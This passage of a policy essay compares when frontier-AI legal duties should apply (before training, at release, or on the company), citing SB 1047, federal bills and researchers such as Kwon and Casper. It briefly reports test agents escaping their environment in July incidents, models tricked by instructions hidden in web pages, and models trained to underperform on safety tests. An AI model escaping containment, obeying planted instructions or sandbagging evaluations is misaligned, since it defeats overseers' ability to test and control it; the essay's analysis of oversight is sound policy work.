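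This works best for one long run on rented chips. Google and some other developers own data centres, so the main source of evidence about their training is the company itself. Reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data can also be split into jobs that look like ordinary business. The hypothetical developer's smaller model passed 10^25 FLOP through 20 days of extra training on only 5,000 chips, and a cloud company would have had no particular reason to mention it.

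An authority does not need proof of a training run to start asking about one, though. It only needs to know that a company has enough chips for a frontier run, and buying or renting 50,000 accelerators is difficult to hide. This approach works well for the largest runs but poorly for the many smaller updates that follow. No authority appears to have found an undeclared training run this way in 2026, so the approach remains untested.

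### Precautions that have to come first

A model can be stolen before its training ends. Kwon and Casper list measures that would protect a very capable internal model, including development systems cut off from the internet, hardware that makes the weights hard to extract, and checks on staff and suppliers. These take time and money to set up, so a developer that starts only after a worrying test result will be too late.

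The usual objections are that companies protect expensive assets without being told to, and that a rule based on crude computation figures would impose heavy security on some harmless models. To address the second objection, Heim and Koessler would let a developer drop a precaution once tests show it is unnecessary.

The first point does not account for who bears the loss. Suppose better security adds $10 million to the invented developer's costs, and stolen weights could lead to $1 billion of damage. Society gains if the spending lowers the chance of that damage by more than one percentage point. But the developer would probably not pay the whole $1 billion, and it would still have its own copy of the model after the theft. Kwon and Casper also note that strong security slows a company down when its rivals are in a hurry.

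The July incidents support early containment, because the test environment had to be secure before the agents started work. They provide little evidence about theft, because they involved agents escaping rather than a thief breaking in.

### What nobody can know before training

Critics of training triggers object most strongly to the claim that a law can demand safety before there is a model to examine. Scaling laws, the observed relationships between computation and performance, predict a model's average error fairly well. Particular abilities are harder to predict, and some appear to jump as models grow, although Heim and Koessler note that part of this effect comes from coarse tests that record only right or wrong answers.

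Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a dangerous skill or a tendency to deceive is likely to arise during training, when the developer finds it hardest to measure. They suggest that sometimes there may be no definite fact about what a model can do until training ends.

The objection is valid for any duty whose content depends on a forecast of the model's abilities, but most duties that lawmakers have proposed for this stage don't depend on one.

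| Duty before training | What the developer has to know | Need for a forecast of abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the authorities of the run | Number of chips, duration, expected utilisation | None |
| Secure the weights and the test environment | Who might attack, and what the model could reach | A rough one, to decide how much security is enough |
| Be able to stop the run and every copy it controls | Where the copies are | None |
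| Write down the tests, and the results that would halt training | Which abilities would be dangerous in any model | None |
| Show that the planned model will be harmless | What this model will be able to do | Full |
| Obtain a licence to train | Whatever the licence requires | Full if the regulator judges the future model; little if it inspects safeguards |

SB 1047's spring draft included a duty to refrain from dangerous training, which required developers to forecast, before training a model, whether it would be dangerous. The eight preconditions in the final text did not require that forecast. Critics who treat the two versions alike are making an argument that is good against the draft but mostly doesn't apply to the final bill.

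Developers can also predict a model's dangerous abilities more easily than they can rule them out. If a company's last model could find serious flaws in software, the company can reasonably expect its larger successor to do so as well, but it cannot reasonably promise that the successor will have no new dangerous skill. A law could therefore require a notice listing the expected abilities without requiring the developer to rule out others, and the authority would have a better idea of what the model might do.

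Duties that need no forecast also have a weakness, because they work only if later tests are effective and the company follows its plan. If the hypothetical developer tested a saved copy every ten days, a dangerous ability could go unnoticed for up to ten days, provided the test could detect it. OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of tests on the trained model, which fits the critics' view that developers learn how models behave by examining them, not by making predictions.

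A wider dispute also exists over whether to act on thin evidence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warns that early measures might prove unnecessary or ineffective, but that waiting might leave society unprepared if AI capabilities advance suddenly. Light duties that produce evidence, such as notices and tests, are the natural compromise, because a legislature loses little if they later prove pointless.

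### The case for waiting until release

A model on a private cluster can hurt people if it escapes, if someone steals it, or through its developer's own use. Once it is on sale, any customer can misuse it, and its mistakes can reach anyone who relies on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system that hundreds of millions of people and businesses use, and that attackers can trick by hiding instructions in web pages. These harms grow with the number of users, so it makes sense for a law to impose the heaviest duties just before release increases that number from a few hundred staff to millions.

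By release, the developer also has a model to test. But the test covers the model only as it is at that moment, and users later give it tools, more time to think and new instructions. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se", because safety depends on the system around the model and on continuous monitoring. This is a reason to add duties after release, but the check at release is still useful, particularly for published weights.

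The federal government already intervenes at release, without a statute setting the terms. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for selected partners at the government's request, and by 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch. ARI says the administration regularly holds up releases on criteria it has not specified. The GPT-5.6 launch shows that government control over release can work when the company cooperates, but this control does not cover unreleased models. Eight days after news of the clearance, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, which involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

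The remaining argument for a release trigger is that it lowers the cost of compliance for research. A laboratory that trained ten models and sold one would do the paperwork only once. Supporters of earlier duties reply that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP leaves nearly all research unaffected. In its analysis of SB 1047, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also argued that the bill's risk assessments largely matched what developers already claimed to do. That weakens the objection about cost, although a voluntary practice becomes more expensive once lawyers have to defend it.

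Moving duties further downstream, from release to particular uses, doesn't necessarily make them lighter. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that the legislature did not pass, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected access to jobs, credit and similar services. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a small business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write both, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Release has an advantage over use as a trigger because it puts the work on a few developers that understand the model.

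### What a release trigger encourages

Kwon and Casper expect companies that profit from using AI labour internally to adapt to whatever rules apply in order to keep that advantage. If oversight concentrates on release, companies may keep their most capable systems internal, where oversight is weakest. Kwon and Casper add that internal use causally precedes external use, because today's internal models help determine which products exist tomorrow.

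There is little evidence that the law gives developers an incentive to withhold models. Withholding a model saves a developer little compared with the cost of training it, and the companies that held models back in 2026 appear to have had other reasons. Anthropic pointed to Mythos's skill at attacking software, and OpenAI had worrying test results. These cases support the claim that some of the strongest models stay inside companies, which is a problem for any law that applies only at release, but they do not show that the law is the reason.

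Release dates are also becoming less useful as a trigger for legal duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a law can define a "new model" well. A strict definition would require a report for every small adjustment, while a loose one might miss an important adjustment. A model used only inside a company may have no launch to define.

### Duties on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by regulating the company instead of the model. Their sample clause covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion (an illustrative figure) on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The developer would report at regular intervals on new abilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or supplying, and report major decisions in between, so its duties would not depend on when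 one model ended and another began.

One argument for regulating frontier developers rather than individual models is an analogy with American financial regulation. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does next, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's failures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so much of financial regulation applies to the bank. On this view, frontier developers are more like banks than drugmakers.

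The approach also covers risks that don't come from any single model. A company might lose a valuable training method to a foreign government, fail to screen out a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee meant to restrain the company. It might also combine a capable agent that knows little about biological weapons with a weaker model that knows a good deal, creating a danger that neither model poses alone.

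Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections. Companies could split their spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators already look through such arrangements, and the few firms at the frontier would find them hard to disguise. The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities will spread to firms below the spending threshold. They concede that their approach might then be inadequate, but think it would still be needed for the leading firms.

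At $216 million a run, the invented developer could train four such models in a year for $864 million and stay under the $1 billion line if it spent little on anything else. A trading firm with one powerful private model would probably not be covered either. ARI's blueprint combines a company test with a model test. It covers a developer that has trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. That would cover both firms and, unlike the revenue test in the state laws, a start-up that sells nothing.

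Placing duties on the company is the best answer to the problem of deciding when a model was released, and it works well for models that are withheld. Someone must still decide whether the company has to secure its systems before a training run or report on them afterwards.

### Filters, measured abilities and internal use

Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to serve only as a first filter. Crossing it would bring oversight, testing and a few precautions that the developer could later drop. The test results would then determine which safeguards the model needs. They argue that duties should be burdensome or final only when the measure that triggers them is accurate. As precedents outside AI, they cite American environmental regulators, who study a site only after finding that a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and the EU, which gives extra duties to online platforms with at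 least 45 million monthly users.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give the best reason not to base duties directly on measured abilities, which is that a company would then have a motive not to measure them. If a positive test for help with biological weapons brought a company under the law, its safest legal course would be to run no test. The filter solves this by making the test compulsory for every company above the threshold. A company could still train its model to do badly on the test, a form of gaming that Kwon and Casper also expect.

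Kwon and Casper would also require a new assessment after events such as a system operating beyond set limits, moving into high-stakes work, or showing a pattern of worrying behaviour. These triggers suit internal models because they can apply without a launch. They depend on the company noticing and admitting what happened, so Kwon and Casper pair them with sanctions, including a ban on external release until the company has shown that it complies internally. The ban would immediately affect a company that sells to the public, but not one that sells nothing.

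### Proposals to slow, supervise or license development

In 2023 a Senate framework published by Blumenthal's office proposed that developers of general-purpose models should register with an independent body, and that their licences should depend on risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting. The laws that followed imposed lighter requirements. By December 2026 Congress had several much stronger proposals before it, but none had become law.

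The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) dates the bill to 23 September and reports that it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need authorisation to develop qualifying models and approval before deploying them, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the department could redefine "advanced" AI as the technology changed.

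Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, says development above 10^25 operations would pause until a federal review process was running. If that is right, a developer in California would have to stop its run at the same amount of computation that requires it to send a short notice to Brussels, which the invented developer reaches on day 6. That is the reverse of Heim and Koessler's rule, since it attaches the most drastic consequence to a crude measure and a low threshold. Supporters can reply that a pause is supposed to be broad and temporary, but that reply gets weaker the longer the government takes to set up the review.

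*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. Kwon and Casper mention two precedents for this approach in other industries, the inspectors stationed at American nuclear plants and the trial plans that drug companies submit to the regulator before testing a medicine on people.

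The SAFE draft would also let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to stay within limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on the inputs to development. A cap on inputs can take effect before training. If a company could at most triple its computation from one model to the next, the invented developer would know that its next run must stop at 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP. A cap on capabilities brings back the forecasting problem, because a company learns that it has exceeded the cap only after training the model.

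Requiring a licence before release delays products, but the developer's engineers can still use the unlicensed model to build the next one. Legislators who want to control the pace of development therefore have to impose duties on training or internal use, whatever they think of the arguments about harm to the public.

Some of the pressure for this comes from within the companies. More than 1,300 employees, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a July statement called Pacing the Frontier, according to Representative George Whitesides's office. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for a particular slowdown, so their request could be met without anyone slowing down. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which responds to the statement, would track such research without licensing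 it.

The companies have also accepted voluntary supervision. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the September accord with President Trump as focused mainly on voluntary steps such as internal and external audits. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has since given developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three of the leading companies have weakened their safety promises or found ways round them in the past two years. ARI campaigns for binding rules and so has an interest in making this claim, but a promise that a company can rewrite is plainly weaker than a statute at any stage of a model's life.

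ARI's alternative combines minimum federal standards with an emergency power. Officials could immediately halt development, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they went to court, where they would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. By comparison, a provisional order under the July version of the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days. Because ARI's power depends on evidence rather than a forecast, it largely avoids the objection that sank SB 1047's early drafts, but the order would often come late.

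*Liability for misuse of models*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a proposal by Ball, a critic of regulation, for private bodies to govern AI developers. The government would license these bodies rather than the models, and would review the licences periodically. Ball presents the arrangement as transitional. A private body could move a duty from release to training much faster than a legislature could, but a body competing for developers' business would have a reason not to.

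Whether a duty attaches to training or to release also matters in the dispute between Washington and the states. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an earlier bill, GAAIA, would have barred states from regulating development in general while leaving deployment to them, so a state law's survival would have depended on which stage triggered it. Supporters of the July FRONTIER Act, such as Representative Scott Peters, wanted uniform standards in place of what he called a "fifty-state patchwork" (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Obernolte's office). None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would now override stronger state laws.

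Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. They will lack the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately and delay most other measures for 18 months. If it became law in March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028, after annual audits start in Illinois that January.
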